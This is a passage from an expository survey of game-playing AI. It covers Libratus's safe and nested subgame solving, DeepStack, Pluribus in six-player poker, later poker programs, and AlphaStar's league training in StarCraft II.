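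Brown and Sandholm call the extra room a gift. For example, a sensible opponent immediately folds a 2 and 7 of different suits, considered the worst starting hand in hold'em. Earlier safe methods still defended against that hand in later betting rounds, which weakened their defence against hands the opponent might really have. Sandholm explained in Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) that if a player's mistake costs $372, Libratus can give back up to $372 and be no worse off.

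Libratus gave up part of the strict guarantee that it would do no worse than its blueprint. That guarantee requires the alternative payoffs to be upper bounds on what the opponent could earn, but upper bounds made play overcautious, so Libratus used estimates instead. Brown and Sandholm proved that if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the final strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one obtainable by changing only those subgames.

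The bound is useful only if the estimates are good, but even a poor strategy can produce good estimates. In a smaller form of hold'em with two betting rounds, Brown and Sandholm calculated that the first player loses 37 mbb/game under perfect play. An abstraction 0.02 percent of the size of that game gave the first player a strategy that could lose 112 mbb/game to the right opponent. Yet the abstraction's estimate of the loss under perfect play was 35 mbb/game, close to the true loss of 37.

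Libratus used safe solving with one exception. When a hand first reached the third betting round, the program used the unsafe method, which relies on a guess about the opponent's range but often works well and needs less stored information. All later solving in the hand was safe. Safe solving needs only the program's own range, which it can calculate exactly, and a value for each opposing hand, and it produces the opponent's range as part of the solution.

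### How much the method helped

Full no-limit hold'em is too big for anyone to measure exploitability exactly, so Brown and Sandholm tested the program on smaller versions with two or three betting rounds. In these tests, it solved the subgame only once, at the start of the last round.

| Exploitability in mbb/game | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
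| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving was the better method in the small game and nearly as good in the three-round game. In the large two-round game it did very badly, and a better blueprint would not have prevented this. The fuller results in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving* show that with 200 groups of hands, unsafe solving cut exploitability in that game from 284 to 66. With 30,000 groups, where the blueprint was already far more accurate, it raised exploitability from 41 to 397. Someone using unsafe solving on a game too large to check would not know whether it had lowered exploitability or raised it.

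The second test dealt with bets that the abstraction leaves out. Treating a $101 bet as $100 does little harm, but the right response to $150 may be quite different from the right response to $100 or $200. When an opponent bet in the later rounds, Libratus built a new subgame that included the exact bet. It set the alternative payoff for each opposing hand to the most that hand could have earned with a bet already in the abstraction, so that an odd bet size would not leave the opponent better off. Libratus repeated this for every later bet in the hand, which is why the method is called nested subgame solving.

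For the test, Brown and Sandholm used a game with bets of half the pot, three quarters of the pot and the full pot, and removed the middle size from one player's abstraction. Rounding the missing bet to a nearby size gave an exploitability of 1,465 mbb/game, about twice what a player loses by folding every hand in full hold'em. Nested solving reduced exploitability to 148 with the unsafe method and 119 with the safe one.

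Starting with the first subgame it solved in a hand, Libratus also scaled all its bets up or down by a random amount of up to 8 percent, so the humans kept facing bet sizes they had not seen before.

### The self-improver

In the first two rounds Libratus normally played from the blueprint, because the blueprint was already very detailed there and solving so much of the game during play would have required heavy grouping. It still rounded the opponent's bets to the blueprint's sizes, which left small errors whenever a human bet fell between two of them.

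Each day of the match, the self-improver collected the first-round bet sizes that the four professionals had used. It ranked them by how often they came up and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint. Overnight, the supercomputer computed strategies for the top-ranked sizes, usually three, and by morning Libratus could add those that had converged enough to the blueprint.

The procedure in Brown and Sandholm's paper ranks bets only by how often the humans made them and how far they were from the nearest size already covered by Libratus's strategy. It doesn't measure whether a bet made money, so a bet that the humans made often could rank first even if it was losing them money. Sandholm's description to Fortune (2017) suggests otherwise, because he said the program found the holes in its strategy that were biggest and that opponents had exploited most often.

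The self-improver was mostly not an opponent model. It pooled the bets of all four players and used them to decide what to compute next, but the computation itself assumed a strong opponent, as the blueprint did. Against four different professionals, Libratus might have computed responses to different bets, but its response to any particular bet would have been essentially the same. Under Albrecht and Stone's very broad definition, one could call the ranking a prediction that tomorrow's bets will resemble today's. That prediction would concern only which situations come up and would not affect how Libratus played them.

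Brown and Sandholm say only that Libratus did not exploit its opponents "to a first approximation", and one form of its self-improver was a partial exception. Normally, when solving for a new bet size, the program also gave the simulated opponent a standard alternative size. A second form of the self-improver left this out, in effect assuming that the opponent always bets the new size. They call this form riskier and even exploitative. Libratus used its results only against an opponent who chose that size most of the time. That is an opponent model in the ordinary sense, because a fact about one person's habits changed how the program played, but it is very limited and includes nothing about what the person believed or intended.

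### Losing to professionals in 2015

Brown, Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried had already lost one match like this with an earlier program, Claudico. Ganzfried describes the format in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015). Four leading specialists, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, each played 20,000 hands at a Pittsburgh casino. To reduce the effect of luck, the players were paired, and each was dealt the cards that Claudico held against the other.

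The humans finished $732,713 ahead in play money, or about 92 mbb/game. According to The Robot Report, Li won $529,033 of this, while Les lost $80,482. Carnegie Mellon University called the match a statistical tie because the lead fell just short of significance. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also puts the result on the very edge of significance. The term is statistically fair, but it understates the humans' lead, which was large by professional standards.

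Claudico combined an abstraction with unsafe solving late in the hand, and the players found the gaps between the bet sizes in its abstraction. Les explains in *Humans Out-Play an AI at Texas Hold 'Em* (2015) that Li "started using the most unusual bet sizes", which often fell in those gaps. Nested solving and the self-improver were meant to remove this weakness.

### The match of January 2017

Kim and Les came back in 2017 with Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. They played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. Each player was guaranteed $20,000 of a $200,000 purse, and the rest of his share depended on how much better he did than the worst of the four.

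Libratus won by 147 mbb/game, or $1,766,250 in play money, and beat each player individually. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, treating the hands as independent, though they offer the figure mainly to indicate how much luck was involved. The hands weren't entirely independent, because both sides changed their play during the match. Still, the margin is about three and a half times its standard error, so modest dependence would not change the conclusion.

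At first, the players did not feel outclassed. They lost ground early on, but recovered on the fourth and sixth days and came within $50,000 of the lead. Engadget reports that they spent each evening going through the day's hands together, using data from the university. After the sixth day they agreed to reraise with every hand, using a specific bet size that they had reason to think Libratus handled badly. Kim called it a "crazy strategy we would never do online". It failed, and they never got close to the lead again.

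Chou said of the following days, in SiliconANGLE (2017), that "every time we find a weakness", it was gone by the next day. Some of the players suspected that Libratus was adapting to each of them individually, and some outsiders speculated that its developers were altering it. Sandholm attributed the changes to the self-improver. The reraising plan would have been an obvious target for it, because the plan repeated one unusual bet size.

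It is hard to tell how much the overnight repairs contributed. The test matches against Baby Tartanian8 did not measure them. Daily results are also very noisy. If the hands were independent, the reported p-value implies that luck alone would typically move a day's total by about $100,000 in either direction. A weakness that seemed to work one day and not the next may therefore never have existed. Les and Kim admitted that they had been unlucky with the reraising plan. McAulay missed the statistics display he used online, and said that without the numbers "you don't know if you're being paranoid or not".

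Les told GeekWire that Libratus would bet all of its $19,000 when there was only about $2,000 in the pot. Kim, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*, said that people usually have one or two bet sizes for a situation and Libratus had perhaps 10 or 15, which he thought would be far too complicated for a human to do correctly. According to Nautilus, he had also said halfway through the match that it felt as if his opponent could see his cards. Libratus could not, but a player facing well-balanced bets will often fold the better hand or call with the worse one, which may feel much the same.

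Too much changed between the two matches for a clean before-and-after comparison. Two of the four humans were different. Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*, put that program's computation at just over a million core hours, far less than Libratus used. The tests on small games are better evidence that safe and nested solving mattered, because the rest of the program stayed the same in those tests.

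### DeepStack, a different route

While Libratus was in preparation, a group from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague built DeepStack, another program for the same game (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). DeepStack solves the game again at every decision instead of using a blueprint. It takes one action from each solution and discards the rest, a method the group calls continual re-solving.

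From one decision to the next, DeepStack keeps only its own range and a value for each hand the opponent might hold. These values serve the same purpose as the alternative payoffs in Libratus. Neither the range nor the values change when the opponent bets. DeepStack does not need to infer what the bet reveals about the opponent's cards, because its next calculation works out which hands would be worth playing on with. It does use an estimate of the opponent's range as a shortcut at the start of each betting round. If DeepStack acts first in the round and the estimate is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

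Early in a hand, too much of the game remains to solve it to the end, so DeepStack searches to the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the rest. The network takes in the pot, the shared cards and both players' ranges, and estimates the value of every hand each player could hold. Moravčík and colleagues trained it on 10 million random situations from the third betting round and a million from the second, all solved in advance. With only a few bet sizes in the search, DeepStack could act within five seconds on a single graphics card, whereas Libratus used 50 supercomputer nodes for each game it was playing.

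Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack in November and December 2016, before the Libratus match. They recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands online. Only 11 finished. Over 44,852 hands DeepStack won 492 mbb/game, or 486 after a correction that removes much of the luck. Against the 11 who finished, the corrected figure was 394. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin, and its estimated win of 70 mbb/game against the eleventh was within the margin of error.

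The claim to have been first to beat the best human players belongs to Libratus rather than DeepStack. Brown and Sandholm object that DeepStack's opponents were professionals but not specialists in the two-player game. Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, accepted that Sandholm's players were stronger, according to Financial Advisor. The match conditions also suggest that DeepStack faced weaker play, since its opponents could play up to four games at once and only the top three finishers won prizes, the largest being 5,000 Canadian dollars. DeepStack's much larger margin therefore doesn't show that it was the stronger program.

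Brown and Sandholm also object that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs head to head, as Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8. Moravčík and colleagues had already argued that such matches are a poor guide to how close a program is to equilibrium. One example is Cepheus's narrow win over a highly exploitable program in limit poker. In no-limit, they cite two competition programs that were almost even against each other, although a worst-case test found one to be 1,300 mbb/game less exploitable than the other.

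When Brown and Sandholm removed rarely used actions from the later rounds of Libratus's blueprint strategy, its result against Baby Tartanian8 went from a loss of 8 mbb/game to a win of 18. They say that this kind of change helps against programs that don't adjust, but makes the strategy more predictable and so more exploitable. In the full version of Libratus, they did not make this change in the later rounds.

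## Pluribus: six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm next worked on six-player no-limit hold'em, the most widely played form of poker. The guarantee that protects an equilibrium player against a single opponent does not apply in a six-player game. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Sandholm had not believed that a program could do as well against several players as Libratus had against one.

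### Why equilibrium play loses its guarantee

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to illustrate the problem. Players simultaneously pick points on a ring, and each wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. In every equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly.

Suppose there are three players and the ring is a clock face. The points 12, 4 and 8 form an equilibrium, as do 1, 5 and 9, and 2, 6 and 10. If one player picks 12 from the first set, another picks 5 from the second and the last picks 10 from the third, each has followed an equilibrium strategy, but together they are not in equilibrium, because the player at 12 is only two hours from the one at 10 and would do better at 1. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one side forms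 an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

A player can also lose because of what two other players do between them. *Let's Read*, a forum post about the Pluribus paper, describes a version of the game in which customers walk to the nearest stand. If customers are spread evenly around the ring, stands at 12, 4 and 8 get a third of them each. If the player at 8 moves to 5, that player still gets a third, but the player at 4 drops to about a fifth without having made a mistake, and the player at 12 gets nearly half. In a two-player game, whatever one player gives up goes to the other, so a player who strays from equilibrium cannot hurt an opponent who keeps to it. With three players, one player's straying can shift money from the second player to the third.

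There is also no known efficient algorithm for finding an equilibrium in two-player games that are not zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve, because any two-player game becomes one if you add a dummy player who just absorbs the others' gains and losses.

In six-player poker, counterfactual regret minimization still drives average regret towards zero, and the program learns to drop actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. But neither property guarantees that the resulting strategy will do well against five unfamiliar opponents. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat elite professionals in practice rather than meet a particular theoretical target.

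### A cheap blueprint

Pluribus computed its blueprint through self-play, using a sampled form of regret minimization. This took 8 days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and Brown and Sandholm estimate that renting the computing power would have cost about $144. The blueprint for Libratus had taken about 6 million core hours.

The blueprint is much cruder than Libratus's. After the first betting round, it sorts hands into only 200 groups per round, while Libratus used more than a million groups in each of the last two rounds. In the second round, an average group covers 6,434 situations, and the blueprint uses the same strategy for all of them. As in Libratus, skipping actions with very negative regret makes up for some of this, and it helps more here because good players fold most hands immediately in six-player poker.

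A rough blueprint is good enough because Pluribus uses it mainly in the first betting round, where it keeps every hand separate. From the second round on, Pluribus searches for a better strategy while playing. In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) call this search the most important improvement. They estimate that looking only part of the way ahead cut the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

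### Searching without reaching the end of the hand

Libratus always solved to the end of the hand, which is impractical with several players still in. Stopping early is difficult because a poker situation, unlike a chess position, has no fixed value.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show how limited-depth search can fail, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium is to play rock 40 percent, paper 40 percent and scissors 20 percent of the time. Suppose player A chooses first, in secret, and searches one move ahead on the assumption that B will play the equilibrium. Rock, paper and scissors are then all worth exactly 0 to A, so the search rates playing rock every time as highly as the equilibrium mixture. But if A always plays rock, B can switch to paper and win every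 time.

The solution is to let the simulated B choose a strategy for the rest of the game at the point where the search stops. If B can choose always rock, always paper or always scissors, A has to play the 40-40-20 mixture, because any other mixture loses on average to one of B's choices. B must make the same choice in all situations it cannot tell apart, so it cannot react to A's hidden move.

Brown and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games this method finds an equilibrium strategy if the opponent has enough strategies to choose from. In poker, giving the opponent fewer than ten worked very well. The opponent chooses separately at each stopping point, so ten strategies at each of 100 points give 10^100 combinations.

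In Pluribus, every player still in the hand, including Pluribus, chooses among four continuations. One is the blueprint. Each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by 5, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the blueprint folds 20 percent of the time, calls 60 percent and raises 20 percent, the version biased towards folding folds 56 percent of the time, calls 33 percent and raises 11 percent.

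If a strategy that Pluribus is considering bluffs too often, the simulated opponents can gain by choosing the continuation that calls more. The strategy then earns less, and regret minimization moves away from it. If it bluffs too rarely, the opponents can fold more, so its good hands win less. Pluribus therefore has to find a strategy that does reasonably well against all four continuations. Such a strategy is harder to exploit than one that fits a single prediction of how the hand will continue. In the earlier two-player version, only the opponent could choose among continuations, which made the program too defensive.

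Four continuations are only a small sample of what people might do, and the proof does not extend to six players. Pluribus also stops its search early only when necessary. If more than two players reach the second round, the search ends at the start of the third round or after the second raise, whichever comes first. In later rounds, or with two players left, it continues to the end of the hand. Each search takes between 1 and 33 seconds on two ordinary processors.

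### Balanced play and assumed ranges

Before acting, Pluribus calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, then takes the action for its real hand. This lets it balance its good hands with the right number of bluffs. For each player, including itself, it tracks the probability of each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, from the viewpoint of an observer who has seen only the betting.

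Each possible two-card hand starts with a probability of 1/1,326, and Pluribus updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule at the end of each betting round. Since it has no access to an opponent's strategy, it calculates the strategy it would have used in the opponent's seat and assumes that the opponent used it.

Suppose this strategy raises 90 percent of the time with a pair of aces and 10 percent of the time with the 7 and 6 of hearts. After a raise, any particular pair of aces becomes nine times as likely as the 7 and 6 of hearts. Pluribus would calculate the same range whether the player had raised every hand all evening or had waited hours for aces.

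This is the unsafe kind of solving that Libratus mostly avoided. Brown and Sandholm chose it because it usually does better in head-to-head play and was about four times faster, since hands that the assumed strategy always folds need no further calculation. To limit the risk, each search goes back to the start of the current betting round, in case opponents have departed from the assumed strategy since then. In two-player tests, starting just after new shared cards appear also tended to keep exploitability low, except in the large two-round game in the Libratus tests.

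### The two experiments

In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. Four of the 13, Jimmy Chou, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Daniel McAulay, had lost to Libratus. The players used fixed aliases, so they could track each other's habits, and they knew which player was Pluribus. They shared $50,000, and each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand depending on results.

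In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information identifying their opponents and could not collude. Facebook paid each man $2,000, plus another $2,000 to the one who did better. It later added a third player, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker (Facebook AI, 2019).

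| Test | Hands | Pluribus's margin (mbb/game) | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| One human, five copies: Elias and Ferguson combined | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Elias alone | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson alone | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |
| Loeliger alone | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | not reported |

Strong professionals typically win about 50 mbb/game, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). Pluribus won at about that rate against a table of professionals.

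The first experiment is the better test of whether the missing guarantee matters, because Pluribus faced five people who had learned poker elsewhere. In the second, the five copies of Pluribus all used the same strategy from the same training run, so they were much less likely to have settled on different equilibria. But the first result is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1 to 97 mbb/game.

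Loeliger's result is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The three human opponents lost an average of 23 mbb/game, with a standard error of about 10 if their results are independent. This is fairly good evidence that Pluribus beats elite professionals as a group, but these matches do not show that it beats the best player.

### Removing luck from the score

All these figures include a correction for luck called AIVAT. Suppose Pluribus bets or checks with equal probability, and it estimates that betting is worth 300 chips and checking 100, for an average of 200. If it bets and wins 500 chips, AIVAT subtracts the 100 by which betting was expected to beat the average, and records 400. If it had checked, AIVAT would have added 100. Better estimates remove more of the noise, but even if the estimates are wrong, the corrections cancel out over many hands, so they cannot favour either side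 on average.

AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for the cards and also averages over the other hands Pluribus could have held. It cannot correct for the humans' choices, because nobody knows how likely each choice was. *AIVAT* (2016) proves that the method is unbiased. In the Pluribus experiments it reduced the variance by a factor of about nine, which made 10,000 hands as informative as roughly 90,000 uncorrected ones.

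The correction matters because Pluribus finished the first experiment behind in chips. Paterson and Sanders (2025), in *Playing the Player*, a white paper from a company that builds a rival kind of poker program, call the result contentious for this reason. They argue that AIVAT only measures how closely Pluribus followed a perfect version of itself, but this misreads the method, which starts from the chips actually won or lost. The raw loss is not very surprising. Without the correction, the standard error would have been about 75 mbb/game, so a program with a true win rate of 48 mbb/game would finish 10,000 hands behind about a quarter of the time.

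A more serious concern is that AIVAT can give almost any answer if someone chooses the estimates after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, did this deliberately with the published Pluribus hands. One set of estimates made every player at the table appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With others, they could appear to prove that any player they chose had won or lost. They recommend fixing the estimates before the match and say that the 2019 results were correct. However, Sandholm also co-wrote the 2019 Pluribus paper, and outsiders cannot repeat the full correction because the published hands do not include the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions.

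### Sample size, reset stacks and repeated play

Paterson and Sanders also say that 10,000 hands are too few and that 50,000 is the minimum for any confidence. Their minimum is for results without a correction like AIVAT's, so the objection largely doesn't apply here, though a p-value of 0.028 is still only moderate evidence. Facebook AI gives a p-value of 0.021 for the same experiment, roughly the value obtained by including 13 extra hands the players happened to play after the first 10,000. Those hands would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/game.

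Every player started each hand with $10,000, or 100 big blinds, regardless of earlier results. This let Brown and Sandholm treat each hand as a separate sample, and 100 big blinds is the standard amount to bring to a table. But the experiments did not test Pluribus with the changing stacks of an ordinary game, or in a tournament, where a player who runs out of chips is eliminated. This seems to be a gap in the evidence more than a limit of the approach, since Provost and colleagues describe a newer program that handles different stack sizes and tournaments.

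The strongest objection is that the professionals had little chance to find a weakness and keep using it. Brown and Sandholm point to the program's fairly steady results over the 12 days as a sign that nobody did, but the data are too noisy to show much. The difference in win rate between the first 5,000 hands and the last 5,000 has a standard error of about 50 mbb/game, so Pluribus could have lost its entire average edge between the two halves without the change standing out.

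The players also had less opportunity to study the program than those who faced Libratus. The busiest played 9,121 hands and five played fewer than 1,600, compared with 30,000 each against Libratus. Brown and Sandholm asked them not to mention the experiment while it was running, so they could not compare notes. They learned their luck-adjusted results only at the end.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which is about a different bluffing game, also questions how well Pluribus plays when several people stay in a hand. Most players fold in the first betting round, so a large share of six-player hands quickly become two-player ones. Pluribus still had to make good first-round decisions with all six players involved. But early folding and the ban on collusion probably both help to explain why methods designed for two players worked so well. Facebook AI notes that poker gives players little opportunity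 to communicate or collude, and that self-play can fail even in very simple coordination games.

### What the professionals saw

Ferguson told Facebook AI that Pluribus was very good at getting paid for its good hands, and that it was "really hard to pin him down on any kind of hand". Elias thought its main strength was mixing its actions at random, which people also try to do but cannot do consistently. Michael Gagliano, another of the professionals, noticed bet sizes that "humans simply are not making at all", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019).

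Some of Pluribus's play confirmed what professionals already believed. Early in training it sometimes limped, which means just calling the big blind in the first betting round, but it gradually stopped. Professionals consider limping a mistake, except for the player in the small blind, who has already put in half the big blind.

Pluribus made donk bets far more often than its human opponents did. In a donk bet, a player who ended one round by calling starts the next with a bet. A commenter on *Let's Read* explains that amateurs often do this when a new card has improved their hand, so the bet reveals their hand. The bet can make sense when the new card improves the player's whole range of possible hands more than the opponent's, as long as the player also makes it with some bluffs. The commenter suggests that professionals may avoid the bet because balancing it is complicated and gains them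 little.

Nobody appears to have published a way of beating Pluribus repeatedly, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because outsiders have not been able to play thousands of hands against it in search of a weakness. Brown and Sandholm kept the code private because it could harm online poker, so outsiders have had only the published hands and a description of the algorithm to study.

### Poker programs since 2019

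Brown told Scientific American that six-player poker was "the final milestone" and that the group would move on to other games. Much of the later development has been commercial. GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training tools, has a program that combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with neural networks and computes its strategy during play. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 194 mbb/game over 150,000 two-player hands, with a reported margin of error of 41 mbb/game.

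Based on that match, Provost and colleagues, who work for the company, call it the strongest program in no-limit hold'em. They may well be right, and the language models they tested in 2026 all lost to it heavily. But Slumbot relies on a precomputed abstraction, the kind of program nested solving was designed to improve on, and Pluribus was not available for a match. The company's program can also play with more than two players, but a two-player result does not show whether it is better than Pluribus at a full table. Like Pluribus, it does not model or adjust to its opponents.

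Paterson and Sanders took the opposite approach with their program, Patrick, which looks for its opponents' weaknesses. In early 2023 it played 64,267 hands of online poker for real money, at blinds of one and two cents, against 7,159 people. It won 30 mbb/game after the site's fees, while the average player lost 130. Before fees it won 138 mbb/game, but this is not comparable with Pluribus's rate against the professionals, which was just over a third as high, because Patrick played at the lowest stakes available, where opponents make many more mistakes. The trial shows that a program can make money by exploiting weak players, but Patrick has not faced a table of professionals who are trying to exploit it.

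## AlphaStar: StarCraft II

StarCraft II runs continuously, whereas a poker program can pause to search before it bets. A typical match lasts about ten minutes, and each side takes thousands of actions, with about 10^26 possibilities at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, a neural network that produces each action from what it has observed since the start of the match, without searching. Anything it has learned about dealing with opponents is in the network's weights before the match begins.

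Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources. Players use resources to add workers, buildings, soldiers and new technology. A player who loses every building loses the match. Adding workers brings in more resources later but leaves the base poorly defended now, and an opponent can exploit this with an early attack, called a rush. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies.

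Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. The rest is hidden by the "fog of war", though players can uncover some of it by sending a unit to scout. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues point out that poker has no equivalent, since no bet turns over an opponent's cards.

No single army is best, because most units are strong against some kinds of unit and weak against others. Strategies can therefore beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. This makes deception useful. In an example from *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021), a player lets the enemy see one type of unit, waits for the enemy to build its counter, and meanwhile builds something that beats the counter.

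### Learning from human games

DeepMind first trained the network to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22 percent. At each step, the network had to predict the human's next action from the current situation. DeepMind then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. Trained only by imitation, the network ranked above 84 percent of players on Battle.net, the game's official online service.

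DeepMind also extracted a summary of the player's strategy from each replay, which Vinyals and colleagues call z. It lists the first 20 units and buildings in the order the player made them, and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The network received z as an extra input, so it learned how someone following a particular plan would act in each situation. DeepMind left z blank for a tenth of the imitation training, so the network could also play without being given a plan, as it did in the later Battle.net tests. The plan in z is always the player's own, so it contains no prediction about the opponent.

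The network then trained by reinforcement learning, playing matches against other copies. It scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training made the actions that led to better results more likely. Two further terms kept it close to human play. One penalized the network for moving its action probabilities away from those of the imitation policy. The other gave it a randomly chosen human z in some games and rewarded it for following that plan, measured by how few changes would turn its build order into the human one.

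These extra terms solve a problem with trial and error. Suppose a policy has become good with ground units. Its first attempts to use aircraft will be clumsy and lose more games, so training on wins alone will teach it to avoid aircraft before it learns to use them well. Rewarding it for following a human plan that includes aircraft makes it practise with them anyway.

### The league

Self-play in StarCraft can cycle through the same strategies without improving, as it did in the bluffing game. A known remedy, fictitious self-play, has the program play all its past versions equally often. But the program then wastes many games on opponents it already beats, and a program that maximizes its average result can still lose every game against a rare strategy.

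DeepMind instead matched each agent more often with opponents that gave it trouble. If agent A is learning, the probability that its next opponent is B is

f(P[A beats B]) / sum over all opponents C of f(P[A beats C]).

The usual choice of f is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p means more games against the hardest opponents. An alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents about as strong as the agent, so that a weak agent doesn't spend all its time losing. The table shows both rules for an agent with three possible opponents, taking p = 2 for illustration.

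| A's win rate against the opponent | Equal sampling | Hardest first, p = 2 | Similar strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The effect is larger with more opponents. Suppose A beats 99 opponents 90 percent of the time and always loses to a hundredth. Equal sampling gives that last opponent 1 percent of A's games, so learning to beat it would hardly change A's average. The hardest-first rule with p = 2 gives that opponent about half of the games until A learns to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation to maximizing the worst-case result, which is the left-hand side of the minimax theorem.

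The opponents came from a league with three kinds of agent:

- Main agents, one for each race, are the ones DeepMind wanted to use. They spend 35 percent of their games on self-play, 50 percent on past members of the league, and the rest on past main exploiters and older main agents they can no longer beat.
- Main exploiters, also one for each race, train to beat the current main agents. An exploiter that wins fewer than 20 percent of its games also gets practice against earlier, weaker versions.
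- League exploiters, two for each race, look for strategies that beat the whole league.

The league regularly saved frozen copies of all its agents as new opponents. After being saved, main exploiters restarted from the imitation policy, and league exploiters did so a quarter of the time. The exploiters did not need to be good all-round players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that accompanied the paper, compares them to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals gave the example of AlphaStar learning to plug the gap in a defensive wall with a single unit. He credited the exploiters in particular, since one of them would probably have sneaked through an imperfect wall.

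Training ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. The whole league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 with main agents alone. Newer main agents mostly beat older ones.

### Practice in place of an opponent model

League training partly replaces an opponent model by preparing AlphaStar for different opponents before the match. AlphaStar receives no information about who it is playing, so to beat hundreds of opponents with different habits, it needs either one strategy that works against all of them or a way to respond to what it sees. It can respond because its network has a memory that lasts for the match. If it sees aircraft being built, for example, it can shift towards anti-aircraft units because that won games in training. This could count as an implicit model in Albrecht and Stone's sense, even though no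 part of the program is specifically designed to predict the opponent.

Practice does not fully replace modelling the opponent. AlphaStar starts every match with the same weights and an empty memory, so a person who wins with a trick can try it again in the next match, when a human professional would expect it. AlphaStar is also likely to respond worst to styles that no league member played. The exploiters were meant to find such styles, but they too began by imitating human games.

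DeepMind tested the main agents against 17 strategies trained outside the league, including early flying units and a cannon rush, in which a player secretly builds gun turrets beside the enemy base. The agents got better against these opponents as training went on, which is some evidence that they learned more than how to beat particular league members. But DeepMind's researchers had picked the 17 strategies by hand, and human opponents could try others.

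### What each part of the training added

Vinyals and colleagues measured AlphaStar's parts separately in a smaller experiment, with one map, one matchup (Protoss against Protoss), and much less training. They rated the results on an Elo scale where a bot that does nothing scores 0, the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot scores 418, and its "Elite" bot scores 603.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
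| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| With z as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, reinforcement learning produced a player weaker than the Very Easy bot. Starting by imitating human players helped greatly, but reinforcement learning then added little until a penalty kept the policy close to human play. A longer run without human data might have done better, but at this scale AlphaStar depended on people for its strategies, whereas Pluribus needed no human games.

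These runs used only main agents. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The exploiters made a bigger difference to robustness. On a measure of how well a league does against the best mixture of players from another league, a league of only main agents scored 6 percent, while the leagues with exploiters scored at least 35 percent.

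Plain self-play reached a surprisingly high Elo rating of 1,519, only 21 points below the mixture of self-play and hardest-first matching. But its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46 percent, compared with about 70 percent for hardest-first matching. A program can therefore have a high rating and still lose the ability to beat opponents it once beat easily.

Another experiment tested which observations to give the value function, which predicts the result of a game. Training compares this prediction with what happened to decide whether an action was better or worse than expected. If the prediction uses only one side's observations, it can't account for a hidden enemy army that has already made defeat likely, and training attributes the loss to the player's latest actions. DeepMind therefore gave the value function the opponent's observations too. Against a fixed set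 of opponents, agents trained with both sides' observations in the value function won 82 percent of their games, compared with 22 percent for agents trained with only their own side's.

AlphaStar has no access to hidden information during a real match, because the value function that uses this information runs only in training. Counterfactual regret minimization has a similar advantage in training, since it controls both players.

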